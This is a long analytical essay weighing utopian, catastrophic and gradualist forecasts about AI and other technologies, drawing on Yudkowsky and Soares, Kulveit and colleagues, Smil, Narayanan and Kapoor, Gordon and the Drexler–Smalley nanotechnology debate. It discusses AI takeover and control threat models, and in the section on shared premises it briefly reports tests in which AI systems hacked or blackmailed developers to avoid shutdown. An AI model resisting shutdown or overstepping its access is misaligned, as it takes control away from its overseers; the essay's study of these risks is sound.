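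Of all the routes to catastrophe, superintelligence depends on the strongest assumption about the power of technology. It requires machines to become more capable faster than people learn to control them, and companies to keep going despite the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept these assumptions, so they want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence, and would support bombing data centres if necessary.

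### Slow loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which AI improves step by step, without any AI system plotting against people. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important but less visible reason is that all three need human work and thought to function.

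About 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't. Once employers expected machines to take over a task, they would stop training people to do it, which would speed up the change. Workers might get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, pay rises early in automation and then collapses before machines can do everything.

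States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used machines for policing and defence, would have much less reason to listen to its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-rich states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and often give them little say. Ideologies have also needed people to spread them. One that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading it even with no human followers left.

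Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice all this and try to stop it, using one system to repair another can simply move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

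The milder possible outcome is "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of what happens. The more severe one is "absolute disempowerment", in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who cares mainly about comfort and health might call it a success. This disagreement is about Danaher's values premise.

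The evidence that people's political power depends on their economic usefulness is suggestive but mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that in both cases the state still depends on citizens who work, whereas AI might end that dependence. No country has been in that position, so we can't settle the question from history.

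This route can lead to catastrophe at almost any speed, including over several decades. It eventually requires machines that are better than people at nearly everything that firms and states pay for. It also assumes that competition repeatedly defeats attempts at restraint. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

### Which routes need a sudden break

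Overshoot requires no break with the past, because past patterns of growth cause it. The decline may be abrupt, but everything before it could look like normal progress. Accumulated environmental harm, one of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, is similar. The cheap weapon he describes is different, because a single discovery could put mass killing within reach of millions of people before anyone had prepared a defence.

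Steady progress could produce a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much stronger if AI capability jumps suddenly. A jump would leave developers little time to learn from weaker systems. If progress is steady, the argument depends on the claim that lessons from weaker systems stop applying at some level of capability, which is harder to establish.

Gradual disempowerment depends on change continuing for a long time rather than on a sudden jump. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Wars, recessions and new laws could interrupt a decades-long process at many points. Slow change could still end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken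 society until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

Evidence that AI is advancing smoothly and spreading slowly would weaken the case for a sudden loss of control. It would weaken the case for gradual disempowerment much less, since that could take longer, and it would not affect the case for overshoot, which does not depend on AI.

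## The case for gradual change within limits

Three quite different arguments lead people to reject both extremes, though their supporters are often grouped together as sceptics. A reader can accept any one of the arguments and reject the other two. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil thinks civilisation depends on too much steel, cement and fuel to change quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, but think people will need decades to put it to use. Gordon, who defends the stagnation view, thinks the most valuable inventions have already been made.

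### The weight of steel, cement and ammonia

Smil titles the closing chapter of *How the World Really Works* (2022) "Between Apocalypse and Singularity". He argues that believers in either outcome overlook how much physical material people need to stay alive. Four materials matter most because people need more of them than of other essential inputs and can't readily replace them.

| Material | World use in 2019 | Main use |
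|---|---|---|
| Cement | 4.5 billion tonnes | Concrete for buildings, roads and dams |
| Steel | 1.8 billion tonnes | Machines, vehicles and the frames of large structures |
| Plastics | 370 million tonnes | Many uses, including most hospital supplies |
| Ammonia | 150 million tonnes | Nitrogen fertiliser |

Making these four materials takes about 17% of the world's primary energy (the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion) and accounts for 25% of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. Smil says no alternative process is ready to take over on this scale.

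Smil ranks ammonia first. Synthetic fertiliser made from it supplies slightly more than half of the nitrogen that reaches the world's cropland. He estimates that without this fertiliser, recycling organic waste and rotating crops would feed only about 3 billion people on largely plant-based diets. In Time, he writes that fertiliser made from ammonia feeds nearly half of humanity.

Industries that produce large quantities change slowly because people have to build the replacement plants one at a time. Even if chemists found a perfect way to make clean steel tomorrow, converting 5% of the world's capacity each year would take two decades. Each year, builders would have to convert plants that produce 90 million tonnes annually.

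Energy has changed slowly for the same reason. In the first two decades of this century, the fossil share of the world's primary energy fell only from 87% to about 84%, while fossil fuel use rose by about 45%. These figures imply that energy from other sources grew by roughly 85%, but it started from a small base, and total energy use grew by about half. Germany tried harder than most countries and raised the renewable share of its electricity from 11% to 40%, but the fossil share of its total energy fell only from about 84% to 78%.

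New technology can also increase demand for old materials. A large wind turbine is mostly steel, cement and plastic. If electric cars made up between a quarter and a half of the world's cars in 2050, demand for lithium would be 18 to 20 times its 2020 level. Smil concludes that the fundamentals of life won't change drastically in the next 20 to 30 years. Tractors will still work the grain fields, and liquid fuels will still power a major share of transport.

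Smil is equally critical of catastrophists, who he says have always struggled to imagine that human ingenuity could meet future needs. The world's population has tripled since 1950, yet the share of people who are malnourished has fallen from two in three to one in eleven, and the number with enough food has risen from about 890 million to just over 7 billion.

Inertia limits replacement more than it limits growth. In 2018 and 2019 China made about 4.4 billion tonnes of cement, nearly as much as the United States made in the whole twentieth century. A determined government can evidently build very fast when it doesn't have to tear anything down first. Smil's argument is also weak where progress needs little material. It is a strong objection to Andreessen's hope that every physical good will become as cheap as a pencil, but it hardly affects Amodei's forecasts about cancer, since a new drug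 might require only a few tonnes of material.

Inertia does not protect anyone from sudden destruction either. Smil describes how a large solar storm could cut off electricity, communications and payments around the world, and he says nobody can prepare for it adequately. A population that depends on ammonia would be in serious trouble if the supply stopped. His confidence that no early end is coming therefore rests on people's past success in solving problems, which is weaker evidence than the tonnages he cites.

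### From invention to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy eventually, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that a more capable system does not change the economy soon after researchers build it, because the improvement first has to pass through several stages. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law.

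| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | A new version of a large language model | Costly hardware, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns the method into products | A legal research tool that uses the model | Unreliable results, and the cost of learning from mistakes in real use |
| Diffusion through firms and households | Law firms adopt the tool in large numbers | Habits, training, reorganisation and regulation |

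All of these limit how fast change can happen, and some are stronger than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits to invention. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years. But they say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

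They explain the limits on innovation by comparing a chess program with a self-driving car. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar feedback loop, in which a better car could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the car further. That took more than two decades, because developers could not let an unsafe car learn by crashing. Much of the knowledge people use at work is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

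Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is sensible. The tool, from the health software company Epic, seemed accurate until hospitals used it and it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already identified.

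The economic effects of AI should arrive at different times in different industries. As machines make one task cheap, people move to tasks that machines still do badly, and those tasks then limit output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

The most vulnerable part of this argument is the claim that AI must learn each job through slow experience in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, argues that this claim implies each round of progress must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. It also counters that a system that became superb at programming might acquire general skills that let it learn other work from very little feedback. Adopting AI might then be more like hiring someone, which firms do in weeks, than like rebuilding a factory.

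### Capability and power

The same essay applies the idea of limits to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its surroundings). They describe a progression in which growing capability gives a system more power, and power leads to loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can keep growing capability from bringing more power, and that safety therefore depends on giving the system the right goals before it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power of even a very capable system by restricting what it can reach.

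Engineers already have many ways to limit a program's power. They can give it only the permissions its task requires, stop it automatically when it crosses a set threshold, make its actions reversible, and audit it regularly. Even a program that finds brilliant trading strategies has little power if it can't place an order without passing an independent check.

This works only if people can still supervise the system usefully. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that in most fields those people will keep up. They concede that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few important tasks resemble it. In most of them, speed matters little and chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or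 at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't regard a small gift to charity as good evidence against the persuasion claim, because people often give voluntarily.

Companies also need a reason to keep the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to supply much of it, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But these are a few companies in an industry where crashes are public and regulators can take away a licence. Kulveit and colleagues fear competition in markets where removing the human saves money and no one notices the harm for years. Narayanan and Kapoor offer much less evidence about such markets, and they exclude military AI.

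In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow diffusion does not answer worries about misuse. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for firms to reorganise. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much governments invest in defences. They say governments have so far been reluctant to invest.

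### How fast people are adopting AI

Electricity is the best-known case of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but, as the economic historian Paul David showed, the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners who simply switched to electric power saved little. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people, all of which they had to work out by experiment.

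ChatGPT appears to be a counterexample to gradual change. It reached 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of humanity, by September 2026, less than four years after its release. People could use it without first wiring houses or building power stations.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer this kind of evidence by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, because growth then slowed and the total was only about 200 million a year later. That objection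 is weaker now, because the number of users has since grown roughly sixfold. The distinction between deployment and diffusion is more convincing, because someone who asks for just one recipe in a week can still count as a weekly user.

Data on working time support the case for gradual change. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive during the hours they used it. On those numbers, low use limited the total gain more than the quality of the tools did. The survey is two years old, though, and the tools and people's habits have changed a great deal since.

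Newer figures on firms suggest steady but unspectacular growth. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use it by early 2031 and nine tenths by late 2037. Adoption could easily speed up, though, because technologies tend to spread along an S-curve rather than a straight line. The survey figure also gives a bank and a barber's shop equal weight, and doesn't distinguish a firm that used AI to write one advertisement from one that rebuilt its business around it.

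These numbers are compatible because an employee can try a chatbot without anyone's permission, while an employer has to decide who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and productive use, but it doesn't yet establish their timescale. After less than four years, the statistics could look very similar whether the technology will take 10 years to transform the economy or 40.

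### What would count against the "normal" view

Critics complain that "normal" can cover almost anything. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and that calling it normal would then be odd, however gradually it spread. The dispute is partly about the word, since Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity normal. They have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

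A more serious problem is that much of the theory can't be proved wrong. Its core is that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that people can influence deployment. In their guide, they admit that this seems "almost tautological" to many readers, and it is compatible with both rapid and slow growth. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a startling breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the theory. This follows from their argument, but it rules out most AI news as evidence. They also chose not to give probabilities for their predictions.

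They have nevertheless named some results that would count against them:

- Strong AGI within a decade: they would regard the theory as having failed or stopped being useful. "Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) here means systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply.
- Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people: they say this would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong.
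- Clearly superhuman forecasting or persuasion: this would refute a specific prediction and weaken their case that people can stay in control.
- A fairly general personal assistant that works without special setup: a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if one appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The condition about strong AGI comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both groups think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if strong AGI arrives soon, AI will stop behaving like one. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years,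 but said they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

The two sides disagree about whether a laboratory can build strong AI at all. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can reach that level only through long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems so capable that the supposed limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of these limits lie outside the machine, so a better design can't remove them. That is convincing for clinical trials and planning permission, but much less so for office work, where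 the main obstacle may be that AI systems can't yet learn on the job.

The arrival of strong AGI would settle the matter, but too late for a forecast to be of much use. A better early test would combine productivity growth across many industries with the share of working hours in which people rely on AI. If productivity growth doubled in most of the economy within five years, we would have reason to seriously doubt the prediction of slow change over decades, whether or not the theory behind it was correct.

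### Gordon's smaller inventions

Gordon's argument is more about the value of inventions than the speed of their adoption. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he measures that value by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. In the United States, this growth averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised it to about 1% for a decade, but it fell to 0.4% between 2004 and 2014.

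He attributes the decline to differences in what the inventions changed. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed almost every part of daily life, while progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information. The earlier gains could also happen only once, because a second toilet adds very little to a house that already has one.

Gordon's 2014 paper *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* forecasts that American output per head will grow by 0.9% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007, down from 2% a year since 1891. Over 40 years, average income would rise by about 121% at 2% a year, but by only 43% at 0.9%. Gordon expected output per hour to grow by 1.3% a year, but he also expected an ageing population to work fewer hours per person. He predicted that rising inequality would limit income growth for the bottom 99% of earners to 0.4%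 a year.

Much of this forecast has nothing to do with technology, so it could come true even if Gordon is wrong about inventions. He also assumes that future inventions will resemble those of the recent past, and he made the forecast before modern AI existed. He had good reasons for basing it on the recent past rather than the early twentieth century, but this method can't be used to predict a new type of invention.

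Weak productivity figures in the next few years would fit both Gordon's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The two views differ about what comes later, because electricity eventually produced a surge in productivity and Gordon expects nothing comparable. If AI took half as long as electricity, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its surge would begin in the early 2040s, when most of the period in Gordon's forecast would be over.

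## Whether utopia and catastrophe rest on the same assumptions

Critics of both extremes often say that people who hope for a technological paradise and people who fear extinction are making the same mistake. They may mean that both groups share premises, such as that technology will soon have almost unlimited power. They may mean that both groups tell the same story, in which a break in history leads to salvation or ruin. Or they may mean that hope and fear benefit the same people, such as companies seeking investors. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others, and only the claim about premises has much bearing on how likely either future is.

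### The same story

Millenarianism is the belief that a complete transformation of the world is near, usually after a period of upheaval. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both describe alienation in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. For Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the trouble with the present world is that human brains learn slowly and die, and people escape by copying their minds into machines.

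Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that even the order of events is similar. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is finally destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In the technological version, machines first make the Earth a paradise and then replace biological life altogether.

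The same story can end in utopia or in ruin. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces today's debate to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who warned in 1993 of a coming "Singularity", after which machines would either casually eliminate people or serve them as if they were gods. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides such stories into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials are mass unemployment, and the rescuers are the researchers who make superintelligence safe.

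Thelot infers that these similarities make the warnings less relevant to policy and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow, because the six stages also fit predictions that came true. In 1801 the physician Edward Jenner predicted that vaccination would annihilate smallpox, then one of humanity's worst diseases. Health workers spent much of the next two centuries fighting it, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

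Predictions can follow the same stages but have very different evidence behind them. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the apocalyptic claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* notes that environmental prophets, unlike older ones, appear to base their predictions on climate models and biodiversity indexes. A reader who wants to know whether the sea will rise has to look at the measurements, even if the prediction resembles the biblical flood.

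Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed or pending dates for the end of the world. This is a better argument, because a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the next prediction of the same kind. But most of those predictions were religious prophecies, and the list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to add it.

The resemblance does affect how much we should trust other people's confidence. The sociologist James Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, finds the same impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, both of which claimed a basis other than prophecy. Hughes thinks such beliefs lead people to over- or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about reducing them. If thousands of people expect a machine paradise partly because they like the story,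 or expect doom partly because it excites them, their numbers are weak evidence that either will come. Hughes doesn't dismiss the risks, but he wants people to recognise these biases so that they can assess the risks more soberly.

The science writer Adam Becker makes a related criticism in *More Everything Forever*, arguing that Silicon Valley took its vision of the future from the science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s, with its space empires and nearly limitless nuclear power. In *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces these ideas back to the 1930s, when the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback promoted both "scientifiction" and Technocracy. The Technocracy movement wanted engineers to run society and proposed a currency based on energy.

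The origin of an idea has little to do with its truth. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, recalls a computer science professor telling him that his fears seemed inspired by science fiction. Haggstrom replied that Hollywood had spent decades asking where AI might lead while academic computer scientists mostly avoided the question. But Becker also makes a factual argument, that the universe sets hard limits on what people can do. If he is right, settling the galaxy may be impossible, no matter which novels inspired the hope.

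### The same interests

The claim about interests is mostly about AI companies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the effects of technology on society, argue that powerful companies exaggerate the prospects of AGI to raise their own value. A company that builds AI and warns that AI might escape control attracts attention. Bareis and colleagues add that public attention is limited, so worry about extinction can draw it away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies.

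In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors, and argued that the world should have the option to slow down. A Swedish columnist dismissed it as crying wolf. Haggstrom accepts that Anthropic may have commercial motives but says nobody needs to settle whether it does, because many independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. This is a good reply, though it is weaker than it sounds if those researchers mainly persuaded one another.

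In practice, the interests often conflict. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. The Center then helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill. So a company can gain attention by talking about catastrophe and still oppose laws that others propose to prevent it.

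Some people who hope for utopia and some who fear extinction share values. *Democratising Risk* describes a "techno-utopian approach" within the study of existential risk and argues that its moral assumptions don't represent what most people want. Someone who thinks humanity could fill the galaxy with happy descendants will regard extinction as the loss of all those lives as well as of everyone now alive. This makes extinction seem far worse but doesn't change how likely it is.

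### The same premises

The premises critics usually mean are that technology will act as an agent with its own purposes, that change will be sudden, and that the technology will have almost unlimited power. Two recent reviews provide evidence about who holds these premises.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, surveyed statements by experts and sorted them into three groups:

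- Dominance: whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to disarm every rival cheaply. AI will take over AI research, so even a small lead will keep growing, and the leader will then use it to develop unbeatable weapons.
- Extinction: people will lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose their power.
- Replacement: AI will do much of the work that people do now, but states and the economy will survive in recognisable form.

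The first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers will find a way to control it in time. This clearly supports the idea that utopia and catastrophe rest on shared premises, although dominance by one state is hardly utopia. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controlled such a system could use it to overthrow their own government.

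Altman's and Amodei's hopeful essays predict dramatic progress within a few years, but they can be read as describing AI that automates most jobs and speeds up science without overturning the economic and political order. On this reading, someone can hope for the end of most disease without expecting anything as powerful as the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Amadori and colleagues don't explain how they chose the statements, so their paper shows that these positions exist but not how common each one is. They also admit that many experts don't fit neatly into one group. They work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company.

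Bareis and colleagues used a more systematic method. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic papers for terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI". They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers and recorded how it defined AI, what it assumed about timing and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

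They found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share define dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness or autonomy. Some describe a sudden loss of control. Almost none discuss the chips, money, data centres or politics that any AI depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception, pointing to resource bottlenecks and falling research productivity. Leggett is another, comparing runaway AI to the market economy, which he describes as a machine that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

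The finding about rival machines is partly a result of the search, since searching for "rogue AI" will turn up many papers that treat AI as an agent. The finding about chips and money is more informative, but papers that leave these out don't necessarily deny that they matter. A paper can explain how a catastrophe might happen without discussing either. The omission matters most in papers that forecast when catastrophe will come, because a shortage of chips or electricity could delay it.

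The review also covers only papers about risk, so it can't show that optimists make the same assumptions. To check that, we have to compare the optimists' assumptions with the catastrophists' directly.

| Who | Does the technology act on its own? | Is the change sudden? | How powerful does it become? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | People merge with it | Very fast, but along a continuous curve | Far beyond human intelligence |
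| Amodei | Yes, on tasks that people set | Five to ten years of rapid progress | Enough to end most disease, within limits |
| Crawford | Mostly as an assistant | No, it takes decades | Eventually enough for mastery over nature |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, with goals of its own | Not necessarily | Enough to defeat everyone |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, but without a plot against people | No | Better than people at nearly all work |

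The premise these five positions share is that technology will become much more powerful. They differ a great deal on speed.

*AI as Social Technology* disputes the premise about agents, arguing that people make a category error when they think of large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. A language model is a statistical summary of what many people have written, so it has more in common with a library, a market or a bureaucracy than with an agent. If this is right, we should not expect such a model to become an all-powerful servant or an enemy with its own plans.

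But a model made from other people's writing can still act if someone gives it a task and access to a computer. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed developers to avoid shutdown. Researchers designed those situations, and the systems weren't capable enough to succeed outside them. Even so, the tests suggest that comparing a model to a library leaves out its ability to act.

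### When both outcomes rise and fall together

Let p be the probability of the shared premise, that a transformative technology arrives by some date, and let q be the probability that it ends in catastrophe if it arrives. The chance of catastrophe from that technology is then p × q, and the chance that it arrives without causing a catastrophe is p × (1 − q).

| Chance it arrives (p) | Chance it then ends badly (q) | Catastrophe | Arrival without catastrophe | No arrival |
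|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 28% | 60% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 7% | 90% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 72% | 20% |

Suppose the chance of arrival (p) falls from 80% to 10% while the chance of catastrophe given arrival (q) stays at 30%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 24% to 3%, and the chance of arrival without catastrophe falls from 56% to 7%, so both fall to one eighth of their earlier values. Some arrivals without catastrophe will be dull or unjust, but if a fixed share of them is utopian, the chance of utopia also falls to one eighth.

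A change in q moves the chances of catastrophe and of a good outcome in opposite directions. If better control of the technology lowers q from 30% to 10%, catastrophe becomes less likely and a good outcome more likely. Much of the argument about AI goes wrong because people answer a claim about q with a claim about p. Someone who dismisses extinction because AI is overrated is arguing for a lower p, and should also expect fewer miracle cures. Anyone who does expect those cures can't say that AI is too weak to be dangerous, and has to argue that q is small. Amodei is at least consistent about this. According to Amadori and colleagues, he has put the risk of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25%.

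The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that q stays the same when p changes. But if AI turns out to be hard to build, companies and governments may have more time to make it safe, so q could fall along with p. If both were 10%, the probability of catastrophe would be 1%, one twenty-fourth of the original figure, and the probability of arrival without catastrophe would be 9%. Slower progress would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by a much larger factor than the chance of arrival without it.

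The other assumption is that the same level of power produces both outcomes. An AI that designs excellent cancer drugs may be far from able to defeat every army. In that case, the two outcomes need different values of p, and the cures could be likely while a machine takeover stayed very unlikely. The reverse is also possible, since someone might design a deadly virus long before anyone worked out how to stop ageing.

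### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology comes close to satisfying both assumptions, because the hope and the fear depended on much the same machine. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "assembler", a device the size of a large molecule or a small cluster of them. It would build almost any stable structure by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded. Assemblers could make strong materials very cheaply from common elements such as carbon, and related machines could repair damaged cells.

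One assembler would be too slow for manufacturing. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of material. Manufacturing therefore required assemblers that could build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, and together they could make Smalley's ounce in about two and a half hours.

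The same doubling made assemblers frightening. Drexler calculated that with enough raw material, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. He warned that a replicator able to feed on plants and animals could turn the living world into more replicators, a disaster known as "grey goo". The fear reached a wide public in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in Wired.

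Drexler himself noted that the chemicals would run out long before the replicators outweighed the Earth. In ideal conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, almost as fast as his imaginary replicator, but it has not covered the planet because it runs out of food and other organisms eat it. Bacteria therefore show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, and that their doubling rate is a poor guide to how far they would spread.

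Richard Smalley disputed the premise both futures share, that molecular assemblers can be built. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so there would be no room for all the fingers needed to control a chemical reaction. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they carried and be unable to release them. If he was right, assemblers were almost certainly impossible, and neither the abundance nor the grey goo was realistic.

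Drexler and several colleagues replied that assemblers needed no such fingers. Ribosomes in living cells already build proteins by joining small molecules in a set order. Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley said that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and so can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and would use mechanical arms to bring reactive molecules together. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together is not enough to make them react as intended, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

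Neither man proved his case. Smalley's objection was strong against a device that gripped single atoms, but Drexler had mostly described one that positioned larger molecules. Drexler could point to ribosomes as evidence that molecular assembly is possible, but they make a limited range of soft materials, and he had no working machine. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

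In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could contain machines that were fixed in place and depended on special supplies, so they couldn't escape. This design would lower q without lowering p, because the factory could still make more factories. It would not stop anyone from building a dangerous replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler said that people might also use such factories to make huge numbers of weapons.

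Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is very small structures and particles, such as the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. These are valuable, but none can copy itself. Grey goo has largely dropped out of serious discussions of risk, and hopes of making almost anything from carbon have receded too. Neither future came, mainly because nobody built the machine both required, though fixed factories might also have made the goo easier to avoid. This doesn't show that the same will happen with AI, where companies already have working systems they can improve.

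### Futures with different premises

The argument about shared premises fails completely when the premises are opposites. Crawford's future of abundance requires people to keep finding new sources of energy and substitutes for scarce materials. In *The Limits to Growth*, society collapses because people can't do this fast enough. If engineers discover a cheap way to extract metals from seawater, abundance becomes more likely and this kind of collapse less likely. Someone who rejects one of these futures therefore has some reason to take the other more seriously.

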